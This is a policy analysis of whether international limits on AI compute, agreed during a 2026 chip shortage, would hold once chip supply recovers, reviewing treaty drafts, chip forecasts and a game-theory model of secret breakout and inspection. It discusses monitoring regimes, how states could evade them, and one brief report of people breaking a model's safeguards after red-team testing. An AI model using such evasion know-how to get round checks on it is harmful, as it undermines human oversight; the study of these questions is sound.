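# Would international limits on AI compute agreed during a chip shortage survive the recovery of supply?

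## How a chip shortage makes a compute limit cheap, and what recovery changes

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. People who want to slow or control AI development often propose limiting compute, because more compute has tended to produce more capable systems and very few companies can make the chips. Inspectors can also monitor compute, unlike ideas, by counting chips and watching data centres. An international limit would be an agreement between states, above all the United States and China, to keep some measure of compute below a ceiling.

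In 2026, AI companies want more chips than factories can make. A government gives up nothing by agreeing not to install chips it could not have bought. Once new factories (fabs) open and the chips go on sale, keeping that promise means forgoing chips it could buy. Each party then has a reason to leave the agreement, cheat on it or ask for new terms. No agreement of this kind has run its course, so the evidence comes from draft treaties, a formal model, and older limits and institutions that began in a time of scarcity.

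### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could cap the stock of installed AI chips, meaning every chip at work in a country's data centres. It could instead cap output, the number of new chips that fabs produce in a year. A different approach is to cap the computation in a single training run, the long calculation that turns data into a model. That quantity is a product of four numbers:

computation = chips in the run × operations per second per chip × share of that speed the run achieves × length of the run in seconds

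These caps leave different things unrestricted. A cap on chip output slows the yearly growth of the stock but doesn't stop it. A cap on the stock lets a company use all of its chips for one very large training run. A cap on the size of training runs lets a country buy as many chips as it likes, provided it uses them for smaller jobs.

Any of these limits is slack for a party if it lies above what that party could or would reach anyway, and binding if it stops the party from doing something it otherwise could and would do. Obeying a slack limit requires no sacrifice at present. A shortage of chips is only one possible constraint on a country. In 2024 and 2025 the usual constraint was electricity for data centres, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By 2026 it was chips. The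 same ceiling may be slack for one party and binding for another. CNAS describes China as severely short of chips, so an equal ceiling could leave China room to grow for years while stopping the United States almost at once.

A shortage limits the supply of new chips but doesn't affect the ones already installed, so a cap on training runs can bind on the day it takes effect. For example, a company with 10,000 chips might plan to run all of them for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days (the numbers are invented). A ceiling of 500,000 chip-days would stop the run after 50 days, whether or not any fab ships a chip that year. Negotiators who hope to use a shortage to get an agreement that demands little at first have to cap the stock of chips or chip production instead. A cap on runs would be harder to sign, but the parties would learn early whether they could tolerate it.

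### Disruption and demand

An earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan could cause a disruption, in which chip output stops or falls. According to CNAS, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. While the disruption lasts, the stock of chips barely grows, so a limit set slightly above that stock doesn't constrain anyone.

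The 2026 shortage exists because demand is growing even faster than output. In June TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that customers wanted more than the company could supply and called the year's growth "insane" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). CNAS estimates that AI compute production is growing more than threefold a year. If output triples every year, the accumulated stock roughly triples too, and compute would reach a ceiling 30 percent above today's stock in about three months. To keep the ceiling from binding for even one year, negotiators would have to set it at about three times the present stock, which many people would not consider a limit at all. A demand-driven shortage therefore gives negotiators much less room to set a limit than the word "shortage" suggests.

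CNAS attributes the shortage mainly to chipmakers' caution. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled their orders. By the time sales recovered, fabs had given their production slots to others, and buyers began placing double orders to be safe. Chipmakers expanded to meet those inflated orders and lost money. TSMC and the large memory makers then spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, just as ChatGPT set off a surge in AI spending. Memory makers were also cautious because repeated booms and busts had cut their number from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

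For a while AI companies got round the problem by outbidding phone makers for existing production lines, but that works only until the lines are full. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the most advanced AI chips, ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100 percent by the end of that year, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked ordinary memory chips and moves data very fast. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many silicon wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

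A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, largely because it needs clean rooms, where one speck of dust can ruin a chip. CNAS reports that customers had reserved all the capacity of TSMC's planned fourth Arizona fab before construction had started. In October TSMC told investors that its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. That is far less than the threefold growth in AI compute. Better chips and production lines taken over from phone chips presumably made up most of the difference, and fewer such lines are left to take over. Growth in compute may therefore slow before the new fabs open, in which case a ceiling would stay slack for longer than three months, though it is hard to say how much longer.

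### What a ceiling costs while chips are scarce

During a chip shortage, a compute limit is easy to accept only if it is higher than what the parties could build anyway. A shortage makes a lower limit harder to accept, because each chip the parties give up is worth more.

Rental prices are evidence of the shortage. Old chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more to rent in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier, according to market data collected by CNAS. Companies that run out of compute have to ration their users, raise prices, cut research or train smaller models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn four times as much revenue with twice the compute. Huang sells the chips, so his ratio deserves little trust, but the buyers whose statements CNAS gathered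 also said they wanted more compute than they could get.

Memory prices have moved even further. In September 2026 one standard memory chip had a contract price of $48, more than five times the $8.70 it had cost eleven months earlier, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise by 98 percent in 2026 and by another 50 percent in 2027, with memory taking 47 percent of the total in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Those figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 percent in 2027, despite the larger total. The extra money pays partly for more memory and partly for higher prices.

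Companies that pay such prices would fight hard against any agreement that made them switch chips off. During a shortage, governments would find it easy to promise not to exceed a limit they cannot reach, and harder than usual to promise cuts. An agreement made during a shortage is therefore likely to set a limit that doesn't yet constrain the parties, so it will be untested when they sign.

### A worked example

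Suppose, using invented numbers, that the parties to an agreement have 100 AI chips between them. Output is low in the first year, and then new fabs begin to open. Without an agreement, the stock would reach 110, then 250, then 600. At the start, the parties agree to a fixed cap of 130.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock without an agreement | 110 | 250 | 600 |
| Fixed cap | 130 | 130 | 130 |
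| Chips the parties forgo | 0 | 120 | 470 |

In the first year, all the parties comply and give up no chips. Under the same text, they give up nearly half of the chips they would otherwise have had in the second year, and 78 percent in the third. A cap that rises with supply would reduce these losses but restrain the parties less. A cap of 90 would instead require them to forgo 20 chips in the first year, ten of them already running, while chips are still at shortage prices.

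A count of chips is only a rough measure of cost. The last of the 470 missing chips would have done less valuable work than the first, so the true cost probably grows more slowly than the count. But scarcity has the opposite effect. The cap keeps chips as scarce as they were during the shortage, so a company can keep renting out each permitted chip at a high rate, while fabs with new lines to fill would sell their chips for less. The difference between the rent and the purchase price is roughly what a company would earn from one chip beyond the limit, and it widens as supply recovers.

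The example also assumes the parties still want 600 chips in the third year. If the shortage ended because demand fell, the stock might level off at 125 and the cap would never bind.

### When supply might recover

Recovery is the period in which chip output returns to its earlier growth path, as after a disruption, or rises above it. In the present shortage output has to rise above the path, because it never left it. Forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and most are for memory chips.

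The early dates come largely from research firms. Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, expects the gap between memory supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible market pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). TrendForce expects memory prices to stabilise in 2027 and drop in 2028, years earlier than memory makers do (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Both firms sell market research rather than chips, so neither profits directly from a long shortage.

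A glut by 2028 is also possible. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that some investors had begun to worry that record spending on data centres would end in oversupply. Investors can profit from falling share prices, so they are no more neutral than chipmakers. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, treated the same concern as a question for American investment policy.

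Companies that sell memory give later dates. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects supply to meet demand no earlier than the second half of 2028. Herbst's report shows Team Group earning record revenue from the shortage, although it also has to buy chips on the open market at 30 to 50 percent above contract prices. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reported that Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028. SK Hynix gave the latest date, telling investors that the shortage could persist through 2030. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reported the company's quarterly operating profit as 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of about 80 percent.

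Samsung and SK Hynix benefit from forecasts of a long shortage, because customers who expect it to last until 2030 will sign multi-year contracts more readily. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, and SK Hynix has already sold more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements. But the contracts are also weak evidence against the forecasts, since a maker that felt sure of four more years of scarcity would have less need to commit its customers now.

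In April, TSMC's chief executive told investors that supply would not meet demand until 2027, but by October the company expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026. 박's account shows that TSMC said this during a sell-off in chip shares, when it had every reason to reassure investors. But TSMC is also building new capacity, and it would lose heavily if the demand never came. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reported that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way, has brought forward its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027, and plans to open an additional 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan in the first half of 2028.

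Those construction dates are better evidence than any price forecast. They also match the estimate of Harvard Business School professor Willy Shih, quoted in Herbst, that new fabs will reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. Shih adds that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived. That history is a fair guide to memory but a weaker one to AI compute, because an AI chip needs a processor, HBM and advanced packaging, and the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be made. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects flash storage to return to oversupply in 2027 while DRAM, the working memory that goes into HBM, stays tight. A treaty's parties could therefore infer very little from a fall in storage prices about when their cap will bind.

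Prices can also fall because demand weakens. TrendForce reported in late November that DRAM buyers had slowed their purchases slightly. According to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), TrendForce attributed this to uncertainty about American policy on data centres, Nvidia's financing of smaller cloud companies and the movement of advanced chips across borders. If weak demand ends the shortage, a compute cap may still not bind, because companies will not want the chips that are on sale. The cap starts to bind when supply catches up with demand that has remained strong. The first large wave of new fabs would thus arrive within about two years of an agreement signed at the end of 2026, but the agreement might not be seriously tested until 2030.

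### How recovery strains the agreement

Once supply recovers, complying with a cap means giving up more chips, as in the rise from 0 to 470. The loss also falls on people with the means to object. Governments have subsidised many of the new fabs, and TSMC alone is investing $165 billion in Arizona. An owner who has a finished fab but isn't allowed to sell its output to AI companies is a much stronger opponent of a cap than a customer on a waiting list.

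Recovery also speeds up breakout, a secret or open advance past an agreed limit, made to gain a lead before others respond. During the shortage, a party that decided to break the agreement would struggle to find the chips. In the worked example, the fabs could add 10 chips in the first year, 140 in the second and 350 in the third. A party that wanted 50 chips more than the agreement allows, and could somehow buy everything the fabs ship, would need five years at the first year's rate, a little over four months at the second year's and less than two months at the third year's. The other parties would then have far less time to notice and respond.

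## What draft AI agreements say about duration, exit and new chip supply

Governments had made several international commitments on AI by December 2026, but none of the published ones limits compute. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). An incident channel could still help a later agreement, because a party that suspected a breach could use the channel to ask about it.

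The companies' promises don't limit compute either. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These commitments are voluntary and concern each company's internal controls, so Nvidia can still sell as many chips as TSMC can make for it.

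Terms that would limit compute appear only in drafts by researchers outside government. Three of these drafts differ a good deal in what would happen once chips became plentiful.

### MIRI's treaty: a low ceiling on training, with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants states to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can show how to build it safely. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent,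 together outside a monitored facility.

This ceiling is low. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that speed. At that rate, sixteen H100s would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in about five years. A thousand H100s would reach the upper threshold in 29 days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, a thousand cost about $31 million, far less than frontier AI companies spend.

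The limit would therefore still constrain companies during a chip shortage. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the permitted computation and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the ceiling, according to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. The ceiling would stop companies from repeating training runs they had already completed. A shortage might make the limit slightly easier to accept, since a company that was rationing customers' use could move chips from training to serving them. But nobody could persuade a government to sign by saying that the treaty required no immediate sacrifice.

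A recovery in chip supply would put less strain on the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues than on a cap on the number of chips, because the draft doesn't limit that number. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to monitored data centres, where companies could use them to run existing models and train small ones. A fab owner could sell everything the fab produced, as long as the buyers accepted inspection. Opposition would come mainly from companies that wanted to train larger models, and they would have objected since the treaty began.

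According to notes on the treaty text at If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt, the draft would presume approval for sales of AI chips between member states but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. A chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a fab can keep producing chips for many. The danger, according to the notes, is that a country could join, build up a supply chain while it enjoyed the benefits of membership, and then withdraw. Members would sell neither chips nor equipment to outsiders, which gives states a reason to join but also makes it more tempting to join, build a supply chain and leave. The stricter rule on equipment would probably do little about the fabs that TSMC is already building in Arizona and Taiwan, and it can't take away a chip industry that a member has built for itself.

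The notes suggest banning new AI chips altogether if inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. The treaty would then face the full pressure of a supply recovery, because finished fabs would have to make something else or stand idle. MIRI prefers to let production continue because the permitted uses are valuable.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if countries keep their chips, one with a large stock might build superintelligence quickly after abandoning the agreement. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, and the others could intervene in the meantime. Scher and colleagues are still "optimistic" that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce it, would be enough. They also list looser supply-chain bottlenecks among the changes that could make monitoring unworkable if states wait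 too long to sign. On this view, a shortage is a good time to sign because inspectors have fewer chips and factories to find, as distinct from the advantage that states have less to give up.

Better methods would also weaken the ceiling, even without new fabs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than GPT-4 used. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, but this research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. A single discovery can also bring a larger saving than the trend predicts. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

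The treaty would have unlimited duration. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but while leaving it would have duties meant to assure the remaining members that it would not build what they had given up. The limits would stay until the parties agreed to lift them. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for that: a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue what people intend), an expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. None of these depends on the supply of chips, so a glut would give no party grounds to demand a higher ceiling. It could still give a party a reason to leave, and a state with a full stock of chips has the least to gain from cooperating while it withdraws.

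### Finke's five years

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. He assumes a ceiling on training computation like MIRI's, signed by China and NATO members. He also assumes that the signatories can't switch off one another's chips, so a state that breaks the agreement mainly loses reputation. He uses the term "relaxation condition" for a test that must be met before the ceiling rises.

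Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms are mostly for states that want to leave before the work is finished. One of his cases, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. It was of "unlimited duration", but either party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States did so in 2002, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states. MIRI's treaty would face the same risk of withdrawal if a government came to see its ceiling as a danger to the country.

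Finke then grades seven kinds of relaxation condition on four criteria. Accuracy is whether a condition tracks the real risk, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy only its wording. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the world has met the condition. Sovereignty is whether a government that changes its mind still has a plausible way out. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. The grades are his own judgements.

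| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
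| Parties specify conditions later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. It is the only condition Finke grades high on accuracy, the criterion he weights most heavily. But there is no agreed way to measure it, and an expert council might weigh the risks differently from the governments that appointed it. Finke also considers a tougher test, in which paid attackers try to make a model produce harmful output. He cites a system that partly withstood 3,000 hours of such testing, after which several members of the public broke through its safeguards within five days.

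Cheaper chips are not among the seven. A clause that raised the ceiling as chip supply grew would be fairly easy to verify, but it would score badly for accuracy on Finke's criteria, because chips can be cheap whether or not anyone has learned to control AI.

Finke's recommendation combines three rows of the table. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not accept those conditions by then, they could agree to extend the limits for two more years or let them expire. A state could leave earlier if extraordinary events occurred, with four months' notice.

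Those dates fit badly with the chip forecasts. An agreement signed at the end of 2026 would expire at the end of 2031, or of 2033 with the extension. Every forecast has the shortage ending by about the end of 2030. The parties would therefore decide on renewal soon after the limit had begun to constrain them. Renewal would require their consent, so a government that wanted to end the limit could withhold its consent and wait for the agreement to expire. A short term may still make governments more willing to sign, because one that is unsure about the risks may accept five years but refuse an indefinite commitment.

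Finke also warns that if AI developers are confident the parties won't renew an agreement with a known expiry date, they can spend its last years preparing to expand. A ceiling on training runs doesn't prevent this. If the world's stock of chips grew sixfold during the five years, a company that kept its share could start a run on six times as many chips the day after expiry without having broken the rules. The parties could extend the limits to cover such preparations, but Finke notes that this would make enforcement harder. A known expiry date would also let lobbyists concentrate their efforts on a single moment.

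The four months' notice is meant to let signatories leave in time to stay ahead of a non-signatory that is catching up. In the scenario behind it, a country that was well behind acquires enough chips for a run as large as the agreement permits and starts building a data centre for them. Finke found that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months and that the fastest completed frontier facility took around four, so he chose four months. That is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

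Finke's calculation starts when a country outside the agreement already has the chips. In a shortage, getting them could take longer than building the data centre, and the signatories might have a year or more of warning that his calculation leaves out. A recovery in supply would remove most of that extra time and increase the number of countries able to attempt such a project. Finke also cautions that construction times could fall, particularly for smaller data centres.

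A short notice period also helps a signatory that wants to leave for bad reasons. By Finke's figures, the fastest builder could finish a new data centre during the notice period and be free to use it for a forbidden run once the period ends. MIRI's 12-month notice period would give the remaining parties longer to respond to a leaver, but would also hold them back for longer if an outsider were about to overtake them. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed. He also quotes the legal rule on fundamental changes of circumstance, but he imagines an outsider's advance triggering it and doesn't discuss a glut of chips.

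### Plan A: an agreement that needs more chips

*AI 2040: Plan A* takes the opposite approach to supply. The scenario, published in July 2026 by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes year by year how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors, led by Thomas Larsen, call it a recommendation, not a prediction. They put the chance that anything like it will happen at 3 to 15 percent, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

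In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their chips, and inspectors check until each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its compute. All new training stops while engineers fit the data centres with monitoring devices. Training resumes in 2030 under rules that make nearly all AI research public. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries then raise a shared ceiling on what AI systems can do, at the same rate and time. They stop raising it in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Researchers work on alignment until 2040, when regulators gradually let development continue towards superintelligence.

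The stock of chips grows throughout, about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that, though the two governments control where new chips go and fabs may supply only licensed customers. Hamamoto puts the stock in 2034 at the equivalent of 60 billion H100s. The plan is for AI to improve more through larger training runs than through better methods, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a method that has leaked.

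Plan A would therefore avoid much of the conflict that recovery creates. Fab owners could sell their output, and ordinary Americans would gain from those sales too, because permit fees on compute and robots pay for a cash dividend to every adult. The hard restraint comes in 2035, when the parties have to keep AI at the level of top experts even though they own enough compute to go much further. That would restrict them far more than a chip cap signed in a shortage, and it would come after several years in which everyone had become used to growth.

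*AI 2040 Plan A* expects agreements like the one it proposes to fail eventually. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it points out that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow that began with START fell apart after about thirty years. It also says that even a well-run indefinite halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. Alexander adds that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The plan's main argument for making progress during the agreement is that, if the agreement is going to end anyway, the parties should use the time to learn how to build AI safely. This assumes that a pause without new AI models would teach much less, which MIRI disputes.

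Friedman, a critic of the plan, reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own analysis gives the deal roughly a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If that is right, the agreement has only about an even chance of reaching its planned restart intact. Friedman thinks the problem is the bargain itself, because inspectors can establish whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders, technology and relative power change. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse. That seems a better fit for a shortage, when countries give up little by making a modest promise, though such a promise may not restrain them much by the time chips are plentiful.

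Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, their Chinese counterparts don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi gives way. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, and that even an agreement with little structure would improve on the present race. That may be true, but a recovery in chip supply would produce many disputes over when to raise a compute ceiling, and two presidents can't settle all of them personally.

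If bargaining fails, the plan relies on the threat that a country that broke the agreement would lose its data centres. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its new ones in Canada, so that each country's forces could reach the other's compute. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that either country would respond to a breach by destroying the other's data centres. If America broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own too, whereas both countries would keep theirs if China joined the race. Destruction would also leave China further behind, because each side may keep some compute in protected storage in proportion to what it owned before the deal, and China would have only a tenth as much there as America.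 The attacker would have to destroy fabs and robot factories as well, or the other side would soon rebuild. Plan A needs a country to attack despite the fear of retaliation that deters both sides in a nuclear standoff.

Davidson's larger worry is that a breakdown of the deal would do more harm as the number of chips grows. Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems at an accelerating pace. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times faster. Compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so an explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would last about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. These figures extend an uncertain estimate far beyond anything observed, but the extra chips would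 be harmless only if the figures were very wrong.

Larsen accepts much of this. According to the short summary, he thinks the building programme makes sense only if faster scaling brings large benefits, the monitoring works and the threat of destruction is reliable.

Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which the parties ban new fabs and new compute but allow methods to improve slowly. He concedes that larger models can be easier to supervise, because they can reason in text that people can read, and that new methods leak to secret projects more readily than chips do. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed something similar, with heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

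Davidson's strongest argument for limiting chips first is that this choice is easier to reverse. If the limit proves unnecessary, the parties can build more hardware, although that takes time. If they build first and then find that they can't detect cheating quickly, they have to persuade one another to demolish working data centres and fabs. A shortage gives governments a chance to impose the limit before the extra fabs exist.

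## How growing compute shortens the time to answer a secret breach

Davidson worries about what extra chips would do after an agreement breaks down. Extra chips can also weaken an agreement that everyone is obeying, because they shorten the response window, the time a party has to detect a breakout and respond before it is too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show how fast this window could shrink. The model is a test for agreements like Plan A, which halt AI progress for some years while the stock of compute may keep growing.

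### Why a later breakout succeeds sooner

In the model, one country leads in AI and another follows six months behind. The leader has just built a system that can automate machine learning engineering. Both countries agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months, but continue safety research and keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so research speed doubles every 12 months.

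Suppose the follower secretly starts work again while the leader stays paused. It can advance through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader has already developed. If its own research runs at a constant speed, then:

follower's speed = a + δG

time to catch up = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, G₀ is the gap when the breakout begins, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. The follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, so a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project as inputs, then fitted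 the other numbers to them.

If the follower obeys the agreement for a year before it cheats, the gap is the same as before, but compute has quadrupled, so the follower's own research starts out twice as fast. It then catches up in 8.61 months. If it waits two years, it catches up in 5.74 months. The catch-up time doesn't halve with each year of waiting, because diffusion in the model doesn't depend on compute.

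Comparing the two countries' AI systems would not reveal this change, because the gap between them stays the same. A rule that inspectors must find a breach within ten months would work for a programme that began on the first day, but would be about six weeks too slow for one that began in month 12.

### What monitoring has to achieve

An agreement could survive a short window for answering a secret breach, since inspectors could monitor more closely. Gan therefore adds a game-theory model in which monitoring costs money and each country compares four outcomes.

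| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | C | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond | T | 3.2 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

These payoffs come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out unanswered. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. Both countries prefer the pause to the race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

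Let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, and w the response window in months. They catch a breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own research, and the cheat ends up in a race worth 1.0 instead of enjoying a lead worth 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because racing, at 1.0, beats waiting, at 0.6. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

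m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

Each country also has to be willing to pay. If a unit of monitoring costs η, which Gan sets at 27, no country will buy more than its gain from cooperation covers:

m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556

A level of monitoring can meet both conditions only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window, and calls cooperation "supportable" if the actual window is at least that long.

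Deterrence in this sense is weak. At the start of the pause, with a 12-month window, the monitoring it requires would catch only 32 percent of breakouts. That is enough to make cheating no better than complying on average, but a government that feared even one successful breakout would want much better odds than it could get, since the most monitoring either country would accept would catch about 49 percent.

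### When the monitoring costs too much

As compute grows, the countries have to pay for more and more monitoring:

| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring needed, findings per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window for answering a secret breach shrinks to the critical value at month 18.9, just over halfway through the planned pause. A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for inspections, even though inspectors could still deter cheating.

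Gan also varies the assumptions:

| Assumption | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation still holds at month 31.8. The game no longer applies after that date, because the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

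Even before these dates, nothing in the game guarantees cooperation. If each country expects the other to race, racing is still its best choice.

### Closer rivals have less time

The follower in the main example depends heavily on copying, and one with more compute of its own would catch up sooner. If it kept pace through its own research alone, it would close a six-month gap in six months, and cooperation could never start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

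China's position is probably somewhere between these cases and the main example. In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind the American ones. *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI, found in October that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The six-month lag therefore looks reasonable.

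The compute assumption looks less safe. In the main example, the follower does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but if the same ratio held nationally, China's own research would run at about 26 percent of the American speed, since research speed rises with the square root of compute. Gan includes a case with nearly the same speed, 27 percent, in which the window starts at 9.1 months and cooperation is supportable only to month 8.0. An equal ceiling on compute would bring the two countries closer still if China built up to it.

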